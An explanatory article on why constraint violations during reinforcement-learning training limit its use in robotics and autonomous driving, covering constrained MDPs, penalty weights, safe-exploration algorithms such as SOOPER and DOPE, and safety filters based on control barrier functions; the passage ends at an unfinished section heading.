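# Constraint violations during training: why they limit reinforcement learning in robotics and autonomous driving

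## How trial-and-error learning produces dangerous mistakes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to control something by trying actions and receiving a score for the results. Researchers have used it to beat the best human players at Go, to make robots walk and grasp, and to train experimental driving systems. It appeals to designers because they only have to judge behaviour, which is often much easier than working out the right behaviour in advance. But when the agent controls a machine that moves among people and objects, some of its trials do harm. Whether anyone can use the method outside a simulator depends on how many errors a learning robot or car may make and how engineers can keep those errors harmless.

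A robot neck illustrates the parts of reinforcement learning. In *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Raffin, Kober and Stulp (2020) had an agent learn to bend a flexible neck into a target pose using four tendons. The state is what the agent observes at a given moment, here sixteen numbers that describe the lengths of the tendons, the forces on them, the current pose and the target. The action is what the agent does next, here a change in the force on each tendon, thirty times a second. After each action the agent receives a reward, a number that is higher the closer the neck is to its target. An episode is one attempt, which ends when the neck reaches the pose or after five seconds. The policy is the rule, now usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network to increase the average total reward per episode.

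An agent that always did what currently looked best would never find anything better, so it also has to explore, that is, to try actions whose results are uncertain. The usual way of doing this is crude. At every step the algorithm draws random noise from a bell curve and adds it to the action that the policy proposes:

$$a_t = \mu(s_t) + \epsilon_t, \qquad \epsilon_t \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

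Here $\mu(s_t)$ is the policy's output in state $s_t$, and $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. Training makes actions that do better than expected more likely and other actions less likely. López and Cruz (2026), in *Fade to...Red?*, still describe independent noise of this kind as the common choice. In their simulated experiments with a robot arm and a robot hand, actions are uniformly random for the first 1,000 steps, and training runs last between 20,000 and 1,000,000 steps.

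In this procedure, the agent learns that an action is dangerous only by trying it. An untrained network controlling a robot arm has no data to distinguish a movement towards a wall from a movement away from it until the arm hits the wall and the score drops. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) gives the example of a factory arm that begins by "flailing randomly" within reach of the people working nearby.

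Exploration can damage a robot even when it hits nothing. Raffin and colleagues limited the force on each tendon of their robot neck to between 10 and 40 newtons for safety, but they had to stop their first run early because the rapid jitter was rubbing the tendons against their bearings and would have broken them. Smoother noise reduces this wear but can make collisions more likely. When López and Cruz moved their simulated arm by noise alone, slowly drifting noise cut the jerkiness of its actions by a factor of 19 compared with independent noise. But it also increased the gripper's average maximum distance from its starting point from about 25 cm to 61 cm, and such wandering can drive a robot into the edges of its workspace.

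In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) deliberately crashed a small drone 11,500 times. They used data from the crashes and the safe flight before each one to train a policy that could steer through cluttered rooms and around moving people. This was self-supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, but it shows that crash data can be useful for training. Small drones are cheap enough to crash repeatedly, but researchers cannot collect data on hitting pedestrians in the same way.

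### Constraints, costs and budgets

Researchers distinguish what the agent should achieve from what it must not do. A constraint is a limit that the designer states separately from the task, such as touching no person, staying in the lane, or keeping each joint within its range. A cost is a number that indicates whether the agent broke a constraint. In the simplest case, it is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for any other. A training-time violation is a breach that happens while the policy is still changing, even if the final policy is safe.

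Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that the field standardise on a model that puts these pieces together, the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP:

$$\max_{\pi} \; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

$J_r(\pi)$ is the average total reward per episode under policy $\pi$, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t r_t]$, and $J_c(\pi)$ is the average total cost, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t c_t]$. The designer picks the cost budget $d$. If there are several constraints, each can have its own cost and budget.

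Both quantities are averages. With a budget of 1, a driving policy that completes nine clean episodes and then commits ten unsafe steps in the tenth is as acceptable as one that commits a single unsafe step in every episode, because their average cost is the same. The model therefore gives only a statistical guarantee and does not forbid any individual violation, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) points out. A budget of zero is the exception, since costs are never negative and cannot cancel out. Designers who need a limit to hold at every moment can write a state-wise constraint instead. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, give the example of a walking robot that can meet a minimum speed on average while repeatedly dropping below it.

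The formula defines which policy counts as a solution, but, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, it does not by itself provide a way to find that policy without violating the constraints during the search. Its costs also cover only the problems their designer anticipated. For example, a cost on excessive tendon force would have stayed at zero while the robot neck wore through its tendons.

### Why a penalty is a poor substitute

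An alternative is to keep a single reward and subtract a penalty for each unsafe step, so that the agent maximises $J_r(\pi) - \alpha J_c(\pi)$ for some fixed weight $\alpha$. This is easy to implement, but $\alpha$ is hard to choose. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. Suppose, with invented figures, that reckless driving allows two more trips an hour, at 10 each, and causes one extra collision every ten hours. The car then earns an extra 200 for each extra collision, so it learns to drive recklessly if the fine is below 200.

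Published reward functions have had this flaw. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, took nine of them and compared a drive that ends in a crash halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine scored the crash higher. None of the nine required safer driving than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American, on a rough estimate of how often such drivers crash. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, which Knox and colleagues exempt from real-world standards.)

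If the penalty for collisions is too severe, a driving policy won't learn to drive, because an untrained policy crashes so often that its best option is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. That may work in a simulator, but on a real car the penalty would be smallest when collisions are most frequent.

Bohez and colleagues saw both failures when the penalty weight changed by a factor of three. They rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for forward speed and penalised the power its motors drew. With a penalty weight of 0.003, the robot stood still. With 0.001, it ran at about 1.25 metres a second and finished the course before time was up. They found it difficult to get speeds in between. Capping the reward at a target speed helped considerably, but no single weight worked well when one policy had to handle several target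 speeds. The same mechanism applies when the penalty is for danger instead of energy use.

Sometimes no penalty weight gives the right answer. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give the example of minimising $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$ while keeping $\sin x$ no higher than 0.5. The answer is $x = \pi/6$, which just meets the constraint. Replacing the constraint with a penalty means minimising $\cos x + c \sin x$ instead. For any $c \ge 0$ this curve bulges upwards, so its lowest point is always at one of its ends. If $c$ is below 1, the minimum is at $\pi/2$, which breaks the constraint; if $c$ is above 1, it is at 0, which satisfies the constraint by more than necessary. No value of $c$ leads to $\pi/6$. A correct weight does exist for convex problems (roughly, those shaped like a single bowl), but training a neural network is rarely such a problem.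 Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar case in reinforcement learning, a task whose best policy no weighted sum of rewards can produce.

*Safe Value Functions* (2021) derives conditions under which a sufficiently large penalty makes the optimal policy safe. In theory an even larger penalty does no harm, but the paper warns that in practice a very large one can spoil exploration. *CSPO* (2026) adds that large weights make learning noisier and the resulting behaviour overcautious. *Learning Robot Trajectories subject to Kinematic Joint Constraints* (2020) compared an abrupt penalty with a gradual one on a robot arm that had to move as fast as possible within its joint limits. Neither prevented violations, and both slowed the arm down by encouraging it to keep away from the limits. The theory in *Safe Value Functions*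 also concerns the policy at the end of learning, whereas during training the agent still has to incur the penalty to learn from it.

Constraints are better on the first two counts. A common way to solve a CMDP is the Lagrangian method, in which the algorithm automatically adjusts the penalty weight, raising it when the average cost is above the limit and lowering it when the cost is below. The designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a penalty per collision. Ramirez and colleagues add that constraints help with accountability, because anyone can check a policy against a stated limit and relaxing that limit is visible, whereas lowering a penalty weight looks like routine tuning. However, the classical form of the Lagrangian method also fails on the task that Calvo-Fullana and colleagues constructed.

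Constraints help much less with errors during training than they appear to. Ray and colleagues argue that constraints solve this problem too, provided that the agent satisfies them while it explores, but meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. The Lagrangian method raises the penalty weight only after the agent has exceeded the allowed limit, so in OpenAI's example the fine for collisions goes up only after the car has already had too many.

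### How small risks add up

Even a low rate of error produces many errors, because training takes so many steps. Suppose the agent has a probability of 0.001 of breaking a constraint at each step, so that 99.9% of its steps are safe, and suppose training takes 1,000,000 steps, the budget that López and Cruz gave to their harder tasks. The expected number of violations is

$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.001 = 1{,}000.$$

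At ten decisions a second, a million steps take 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours of operation. A thousand violations in that time average one every 100 seconds. Each step in violation counts separately, so an arm that stays in a forbidden area for one second adds ten violations to the total. When violations cluster like this, there are fewer separate incidents than violations.

Over a million training steps, an agent with a one-in-a-million chance of violating a constraint at each step would be expected to commit one violation. If the steps were independent, the chance of at least one violation would still be 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a per-step probability of about one in a hundred million.

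A real learner's error rate tends to be highest at the beginning, and it can be far above 0.001. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) describes experiments in which agents without protection broke their constraints on 82.8% of training steps. The most effective of the penalties tried reduced this only to 67.0%.

### The final policy and the training run

How safely an agent trains and how safe its final policy is are separate questions. In the same experiments, a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if it would break a known limit, reduced the share of violating steps during training to 0.22%. Over a million steps, that would still be 2,200 violations. But when the experimenters removed the filter after training, every policy broke the constraints.

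Gandhi's drone is the opposite case, since it learned a competent policy but crashed 11,500 times in the process. *SafeExplorer* (2026) presents a method for reducing falls while a simulated walking robot learns, and explicitly states that the method affects only safety during training, not what the finished policy can do. Ray and colleagues score training safety and the final policy separately, using the cost rate (total cost divided by total steps) for training. Someone who buys a trained robot may care mainly about the final policy, but safety during training matters most to people near a robot while it learns, including one that keeps learning after delivery.

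### What a violation costs on hardware

In a simulator, a violation wastes only computing time, but on a real machine the worst outcome is injury. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) lists collisions and dangerous manoeuvres in driving, and harm to workers or equipment in robotics, as possible results of violations during training. For a factory arm, OpenAI notes, a barrier or a switch that stops the robot when someone comes close may be enough, but a car on a public street cannot have either.

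Damage and wear are more ordinary problems. The four-legged robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet while learning to walk. Wear also changes the robot that the policy has learned to control. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that one grasping policy lost 5% of its performance in as few as 800 grasps because the robot's fingers had degraded. Wear can build up without any single step breaking a constraint, so a cost of 0 or 1 per step can miss it completely.

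Violations also take up the time of the person who watches the robot, stops it and puts everything back. If each of the thousand violations in the example above needed a one-minute reset, the resets would add nearly 17 hours of work to 28 hours of operation. Resets also differ in severity, as *Leave no Trace* (2017) observes: a broken wine glass is worse than a block that the robot has pushed out of reach.

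An operator can also lose permission to continue, even without a collision. On 11 November 2026, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred the robotaxi company Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three Waymo cars had driven into an active construction closure six days earlier, and that the department also cited a car that tried to get around Highway Patrol vehicles during a traffic break. Waymo said the recent incidents had caused no injuries or collisions. Unlike an agent at the start of training, these cars were already in commercial service and had a long record. The company nevertheless paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and continued freeway testing only with specialists behind the wheel.

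## What can be proved when dangers must be learned from data

Anyone who lets a robot learn near people would like assurance, before training starts, that it will stay within its limits. A theorem can in principle provide this, whereas test results are available only after the robot has started exploring. Researchers have proved several such theorems, but each depends on information that the designer gives the learner in advance. The practical value of the guarantee therefore depends largely on whether that information is true of a real machine.

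### Why safety requires prior knowledge

Suppose that a delivery robot can walk across a frozen pond or around it. The ice is either thick, in which case crossing it is the best route, or thin, in which case the robot sinks if it steps on it. The robot observes the same things in both cases until it steps on the ice, so the probability $p$ that it ever does so is also the same. It misses the best route with probability $1-p$ if the ice is thick, and it sinks with probability $p$ if the ice is thin. These probabilities add up to 1, so no learning algorithm can make both small.

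More training does not help, since only the dangerous action produces data that would distinguish the two worlds. The robot needs information from elsewhere, such as last week's temperatures and a rule relating temperature to ice thickness. A little information is often enough. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of someone who wants to learn about tigers and can buy either a tiger or a book about them, and who needs to know very little about tigers to see that the book is safer.

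Theorists have proved more general versions of this argument. They usually measure learning by regret, the total reward that a learner loses during training compared with the best policy. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) points out, citing earlier work by Marcus Hutter, that regret bounds are impossible in general environments, because some contain traps from which the agent can never recover. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) proves that an agent certain to approach optimal behaviour in any computable environment will, with probability 1, end up destroyed or incapacitated if ways of destroying it keep coming within reach. Much of the standard theory avoids the problem by assuming that the expected loss from any single mistake is limited, so that the learner can try everything a few times without losing too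 much. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) drops that assumption and proves two impossibility results that show why caution becomes necessary and how far it can help.

The missing knowledge can come from a person. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the agent starts with no prior knowledge and is never reset, but it can ask a mentor for help, and it avoids catastrophe with high probability. The agent in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns* also has a mentor, and judges each action by the worst of the world-models it still considers plausible. If an event has never happened, it may permanently end all reward in one of those models. The agent then either picks an action that does not cause the event or leaves the decision to the mentor.

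Most methods for robots rely on prior knowledge of the machine. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safe exploration "generally ill-posed" without such knowledge, because nobody can certify a policy as safe without assuming something about how the system behaves. Designers usually assume that they already have one safe policy and that the system responds to similar actions in similar ways.

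### How SOOPER decides when to stop exploring

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) presents SOOPER, an algorithm that shows how these assumptions work together. The designer supplies a cautious fallback policy that stays within the cost budget but earns little reward. This policy can come from a simulator or logged data. SOOPER trains a second policy to earn more reward, and switches to the fallback whenever continuing with the second policy looks too risky.

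The machine's behaviour follows a rule $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + \omega_t$, in which $f$ is unknown and $\omega_t$ is random noise. After each episode, SOOPER fits a model to all the data so far. For every state and action, the model gives a best prediction $\mu_n$ of the next state and an uncertainty $\sigma_n$, which is large where data are scarce. The plausible models after episode $n$ are those that stay close enough to the prediction everywhere:

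$$\mathcal{F}_n = \{\tilde f : |\tilde f(s,a) - \mu_n(s,a)| \le \beta_n \sigma_n(s,a) \ \text{for all } s, a\}$$

The number $\beta_n$ sets the width of this band. A plausible model must also lie inside all the earlier bands, so the set of plausible models can shrink but never grow.

SOOPER next needs a pessimistic estimate of what it would cost to take an action $a$ now and follow the fallback policy from then on. Ideally this would be the cost under the worst plausible model. Searching all plausible models for the worst one is intractable, so SOOPER uses the best prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

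$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma^k \big(c(s_k,a_k) + \lambda \,\|\sigma_n(s_k,a_k)\|\big)\Big]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1 and gives later costs less weight. Wendl and colleagues derive a value of $\lambda$ large enough that, if their assumptions hold, $Q_n$ is at least as high as the worst-case cost.

During a real episode, SOOPER allows the learner's proposed action only if

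$$\underbrace{\sum_{k<t} \gamma^k c(s_k,a_k)}_{\text{cost so far}} + \gamma^t Q_n(s_t,a_t) < d.$$

Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that the budget $d$ is 10 and the car has already incurred a cost of 4. The learner proposes an action, and the predicted further cost of taking it and then following the fallback policy is 5. The total is 9, which is within the budget, so the car takes the action. The action costs 1, which raises the incurred cost to 5. For the next proposed action, the predicted further cost is 6, which brings the total to 11. SOOPER rejects that action, and the car follows the fallback policy for the rest of the episode.

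The switch comes early enough because the test for each action includes the cost of handing over to the fallback policy immediately afterwards. Before the car took the first action, SOOPER had checked that the fallback policy could then finish the episode within the budget. If even the first action of an episode fails the test, the fallback policy drives for the whole episode, and the designer has assumed that this is safe. Part of the predicted cost of 6 may be a penalty for uncertainty. If so, the same action could pass in a later episode, once the car has gathered data nearby.

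The learner does most of its practice inside the learned model, where crashes harm nobody. A simulated episode ends when the fallback policy would take over on the real car, and the learner receives a low estimate of the reward that policy would have earned from there. Triggering the fallback policy therefore earns the learner no more than cautious driving would from that point, so it looks for routes that earn more without triggering it. Ending episodes this way turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one, and the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty for each collision. When Wendl and colleagues removed these endings in simulated tests, the learner got no signal that it was triggering the fallback policy, and constraint costs remained high on two tasks.

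SOOPER also adds a bonus for visiting uncertain states, because at the start the best policy may lie outside the set that SOOPER can certify. A learner that pursued only reward within that set might never collect the data needed to enlarge it. The bonus leads the learner to plan visits to uncertain states, but the real car may still do only what passes the test.

### The two theorems and what they assume

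Let $\bar\pi_n$ be the policy that actually runs in episode $n$, including any switch to the fallback policy. The first theorem is a safety guarantee:

$$\Pr\big[\,J_c(\bar\pi_n) \le d \ \text{ for every episode } n = 1, \dots, N\,\big] \ge 1 - \delta$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost is within the budget in every training episode, including the early ones. If $\delta$ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that some episode's policy exceeds the budget on average. The theorem does not limit how large the violation can be in that case.

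The second theorem concerns reward. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy that respects the budget. Then, again with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\bar\pi_n)\big) \le O\big(\Gamma_{N\log N}^{7/2}\,\sqrt{N}\big).$$

The left side is the regret over $N$ episodes. On the right, $\Gamma$ measures how much a given number of observations can reveal about the system. If $\Gamma$ hardly grows, the regret grows roughly with $\sqrt{N}$, so running a hundred times as many episodes reduces the average loss per episode by a factor of ten. In the proof, the loss comes from planning with an imperfect model and from calling the fallback policy when the best policy would have been safe, and both sources shrink as uncertainty falls.

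The bound is useful only when $\Gamma$ grows slowly. Vignola and colleagues note that for the smoothest common classes of functions, it grows like a power of $\log N$, which is slow enough. For rougher classes, it grows like a power of $N$, and the bound guarantees that the average loss goes to zero only if the exponent is below about one seventh.

**The safe fallback policy** is the most demanding assumption. The policy must keep within the budget under every model that is plausible before training starts. From any state, its expected future cost must also be no higher than that of the best constrained policy. Braking to a halt might meet this condition for a slow robot in an empty room but may not on a motorway. If the policy comes from a simulator, the designer must also know a limit on how far the simulator differs from reality.

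**Smooth dynamics.** Wendl and colleagues assume that small changes in state or action lead to limited changes in the next state, the reward and the cost, and that the designer knows the limits. They also assume a known bound, $B$, on how complicated $f$ can be. Smoothness lets data about one action reveal something about similar actions, which was impossible in the pond example. But real machines violate this assumption whenever they make contact with something. The cost in the race-car experiment is not smooth either, since it jumps from zero to a positive number at the edge of each tyre. A designer also cannot learn $B$ from a finite amount of data. If the chosen value is too low, the true dynamics may lie outside the set of plausible models and the guarantee no longer applies. If it is too high, the fallback policy will be in control most of the time.

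**Calibrated uncertainty.** With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true $f$ must lie in the set of plausible models throughout training. For Gaussian processes, which are statistical models that estimate their own uncertainty, this follows from the bound on complexity and the assumption that the noise follows a bell curve. In practice, however, SOOPER trains several neural networks, called an ensemble, on the same prediction task and measures uncertainty by how much they disagree. Wendl and colleagues found this reliable, but no theorem ensures that neural networks disagree wherever they are wrong. They might all make the same error about a surface missing from their training data.

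The noise assumption seems to matter less. Wendl and colleagues added uniform random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1, noise that their proofs do not cover. SOOPER still stayed within its budget on all the simulated tasks, even though it used policies from a simulator without this noise.

### The race-car experiment

Wendl and colleagues also trained SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car, with steering and throttle updated 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres without hitting them, despite delays in the controls and the motion-capture system that tracked it. The fallback policy came from a physics simulator. In five runs with different random seeds, the average reward by the end of training was roughly double that of the fallback policy, and the reported cost stayed within the budget throughout. Five more runs, with a fallback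 policy trained on 25,000 transitions recorded from the real car, also improved on their starting policy without exceeding the budget.

This is good evidence that the method can work outside a simulator, on a fast system that only approximately satisfies the assumptions. It is much weaker evidence about how often the method fails. Even if the first five runs all stayed within the budget, that result would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to 45% per run at the usual 95% confidence level. Wendl and colleagues plot the mean cost and its standard error across the runs, so a single bad run may not be visible.

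The car could also touch tyres and still stay within the budget. The cost of a collision was the car's kinetic energy at impact, so a gentle touch used little of the budget and a fast collision used much more. This is sensible for a toy-sized car hitting tyres, but for pedestrians a designer would need a cost that treats any contact as serious.

In a simulated navigation task, Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal and compared a fallback policy trained on the larger goal with a hand-written rule that stopped the robot. Both met the constraint, but the robot learned faster with the trained policy. When the learner started from scratch instead of from an existing policy, it failed to master the task within 200 episodes with either fallback. In this experiment, at least, most of the skill came from earlier training, and safe exploration refined it.

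### What an average leaves open

SOOPER's safety theorem limits expected cost, so, like the CMDP itself, it does not rule out individual violations. Vignola and colleagues say the same of their own theorem. The probability $\delta$ covers the chance that the learner's data or models are misleading, while the expectation averages over the noise in each episode, which would remain even if the models were perfect.

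Suppose a crash has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, nothing else has a cost, and the budget is 0.01. A policy that crashes in one episode out of a hundred then satisfies the constraint exactly. Over 75 independent episodes, the chance of at least one crash is $1 - 0.99^{75}$, or about 53%, even though the guarantee holds throughout. More generally, because costs are never negative, the probability that an episode's cost reaches ten times the budget is at most one in ten. The theorem gives no stronger protection against rare, severe events.

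Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a collision 500 steps into an episode (about eight seconds at 60 steps a second) counts less than 1% as much as one at the start. Wendl and colleagues used undiscounted totals in their experiments, a stricter measure than the one in their theorem.

Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that safety on average is unsuitable where one violation may be catastrophic, as with a rover on Mars. They use a state-wise constraint, which must hold at every step. Their algorithm, MASE, takes an action only if its estimated cost plus a margin for uncertainty is below the limit. If it predicts that no action will meet this condition, it makes an emergency stop before any violation occurs and penalizes the learner for the step that led there. Under their assumptions, the agent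 has a high probability of never breaking the limit, even during training.

The stronger result requires a stronger assumption, that the emergency stop is available in every state and returns the agent safely to its starting point. Wendl and colleagues object that such an action can in effect stop time. Picking up a small indoor robot comes close to what MASE requires. But a car at speed needs distance to brake, and other cars may hit it once it has stopped. Wachi and colleagues accept that human intervention is sometimes too expensive, and suggest that the agent would then have to learn to return to the start by itself.

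### Safe baselines in small worlds

Before SOOPER, Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021) combined a safe policy with pessimism about costs in *DOPE*, for problems with a finite number of states and actions, where the learner can count how often each outcome occurs. They call a safe baseline policy necessary because an algorithm with no knowledge of the system may break the constraint with its first exploratory steps. They also assume that the designer knows the baseline's expected cost, $\bar C_b$, and that this cost is below the budget, $\bar C$.

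DOPE estimates the cost of each action from experience and adds a penalty that falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of times the agent has tried that action. After 400 trials, the penalty is about a tenth of what it was after four. Such penalties can stop learning altogether. When Bura and colleagues implemented an earlier algorithm with a similar guarantee, it was so cautious that it kept choosing the baseline policy for long periods. DOPE counteracts this with two forms of optimism. It plans with the most favourable model the data allow, and it adds a reward for actions it has rarely tried.

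With high probability, DOPE keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, and its regret over $K$ episodes is at most of the order of

$$\frac{H^3}{\bar C - \bar C_b}\,|\mathcal S|\,\sqrt{|\mathcal A|\,K},$$

apart from logarithmic factors, where $H$ is the length of an episode and $|\mathcal S|$ and $|\mathcal A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The fraction shows the value of a cautious baseline. If the budget is 10, a baseline that costs 9 gives a regret bound five times as large as one that costs 5, because it leaves so little room for exploration.

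This approach does not carry over to robots because of the factor $|\mathcal S|$. The race car's state has seven numbers. Dividing the range of each into only ten parts would give ten million states, and the learner would need separate experience of each. SOOPER's smoothness assumptions avoid this by letting the learner generalise from one state to nearby ones. DOPE does not need those assumptions, so its theorem is easier to trust in the small problems where it applies.

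### Checking a policy against many possible worlds

Vignola and colleagues start from the same idea of plausible models as SOOPER but do without its charge for uncertainty. Their algorithm, SBSRL, draws a number of models at random and looks for a policy that satisfies the constraint in all of them:

$$J_c(\pi, f^m) \le d - \Delta \quad \text{for } m = 1, \dots, M$$

With enough samples, at least one is likely to be very close to the true system, and the small margin $\Delta$ covers the remaining difference. The policy must also visit states where the model is uncertain enough for new data to improve it. Training stops when no safe policy can do this any more. With probability at least $1-2\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, training ends after a finite number of episodes, and the final policy is close to optimal.

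The last of these results applies only to policies the learner can reach by small changes without leaving the safe set. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle safely on the left or the right, but every policy in between hits it. A learner that starts on the left may never discover that passing on the right is faster.

The theorem can require an enormous number of samples. Suppose that a randomly drawn model has an 8% chance of being close enough in each of the car's seven state variables. The chance that it is close enough in all seven is then about 1 in 48 million, and it would take roughly 143 million samples to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one such model. The 8% is invented, but the calculation follows the form of the theorem's bound. Vignola and colleagues used 30 samples in their experiments with Gaussian processes and five on a real car.

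Even so, checking several models worked better than relying on one. In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL satisfied the constraint in every episode, while a version that used only the average model broke it in both tasks. Vignola and colleagues then repeated the race-car experiment with neural networks, in three runs of 75 episodes each. They first collected 25,000 transitions with a safe policy to calibrate the model. SBSRL improved on its starting policy and kept within the budget, which allowed minor contact with the tyres. The version that used only an average incurred higher costs. They state that the neural-network version is a heuristic to which their theorems do not apply.

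### Learning without a safe policy

Sometimes there is no safe policy to start from. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2021) assume only that the agent receives a signal when it has failed catastrophically. They accept that an agent learning purely from its own experience has to fail a few times, and they aim to keep the number of failures low.

Their method trains a safety critic, a neural network that estimates the probability that an action will lead to failure. Training pushes this estimate upwards for actions that the policy might choose but are missing from the data, so the critic tends to overestimate the risk. Before each step, the agent draws actions from its policy until the critic rates one as safe enough. After 100 unsuccessful attempts, it takes the action with the lowest estimated risk. The method also allows each update to change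 the policy only slightly, because the critic's estimates are less reliable for behaviour that is very different from past behaviour.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chance of failure after every update is below a chosen threshold plus some error terms. One of those terms is divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which multiplies the rest of it by 10,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$. That can easily push the bound above 1, where it no longer limits a probability. They also prove that, if the threshold becomes stricter over time at the right rate, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the number of steps. This improves on a constant failure rate, but if the constant in the bound were 1, a million steps could still include 1,000 failures.

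In five simulated tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. This would be useful for a robot that can withstand falls, and researchers have tried related recovery policies on real robot arms. It would not justify letting an untrained policy drive among pedestrians. A critic trained without examples of collisions has no data on what leads to one.

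### Safety as the ability to go back

An older approach aims to avoid irreversible mistakes without listing the dangers. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) define an exploration policy as safe if the agent could return to its starting state with at least a chosen probability whenever someone calls it back. Their example is a novice pilot with a remote-controlled helicopter, who first lifts it barely off the ground and puts it down again, and flies higher only as control improves.

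The definition must account for the agent's uncertainty about which possible world it is in. In one of Moldovan and Abbeel's examples, a robot can move to a place that certainly has a way back, but the way back is the upper path in half of the possible worlds and the lower path in the other half. The robot does not know which path to take, so it should not go. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require a single return policy that works with high enough probability across all the possible worlds. In another of their examples, a policy looks safe in the average of two possible worlds but is unsafe once the agent accounts for the uncertainty between them. The same mistake caused violations when Vignola and colleagues planned with an average model.

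Deciding whether any safe policy exists in this sense is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel instead use a stricter condition that can be checked quickly. It preserves the guarantee but rules out some safe exploration. Their method handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells, and they also tested it on simulated exploration of Martian terrain. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) combines the same idea with a smoothness assumption. Its simulated rover starts from a few places known to be safe, uses them to predict which neighbouring places are also safe, and keeps a way back as it explores further.

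Ray and colleagues object that requiring reversibility rules out good irreversible actions along with the bad ones. They accept reversibility as a rule of thumb for some robots, but many useful jobs, such as cutting a part to size or gluing two parts together, cannot be undone. Reversible actions can also do harm. A robot arm that strikes someone can usually return to its starting position, so by this definition it has behaved safely unless its state includes the condition of the person it hit.

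## What can be proved when the limits are known beforehand

SOOPER and similar methods have to learn from data which actions are dangerous, but designers already know many of the dangers. A robot arm's manual gives the range of each joint, a table stays in place, and a car's stopping distance follows from its speed and brakes. If the designer can write a limit as a formula and has a good model of the machine, a separate component can check each action before the machine carries it out, from the first step of training. The safety guarantee can then cover every step instead of an average over episodes.

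### How a safety filter works

This component is a safety filter. It uses the model to test each proposed action against the written limit, and substitutes another action if the test fails. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways to choose the substitute. The filter can switch to a backup controller, much as SOOPER switches to its fallback policy, or it can find the permitted action closest to the one the learner proposed. Filters that work on a simplified model with a finite number of states are usually called shields.

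Testing only whether the next state breaks the limit is not enough. A car doing 15 m/s one metre from a wall has not hit anything yet, but no action can save it. The filter has to keep the machine inside a smaller set of states, from which it can always stay safe. A control barrier function describes such a set with a single number $h(x)$, which is zero or more when the state $x$ is inside the set and negative when it is outside. The filter permits an action $u$ only if

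$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\kappa\, h(x),$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes under that action and $\kappa$ is a positive constant that the designer chooses. At the edge of the set, $h$ is zero, so the condition forbids any further decrease and the machine cannot leave. Further inside, $h$ may fall, but the permitted rate shrinks as the edge gets closer. The condition implies that $h$ is always at least $h(0)e^{-\kappa t}$, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

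A nearest-action filter therefore solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

$$\min_u \|u - u_{\text{proposed}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot h(x,u) \ge -\kappa\, h(x)$$

Computers control machines in steps, so there is also a version for discrete time. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), gives the condition as $h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1-\eta)\,h(x_t)$. With $\eta = 0.1$, for example, $h$ may lose at most a tenth of its value in one step.

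This argument holds however good the learner is, so the system stays inside the set even when an untrained network is outputting noise. But the model has to predict $\dot h$ correctly, and every state inside the set must have a permitted action that the motors and brakes can deliver.

### A car in front of an obstacle

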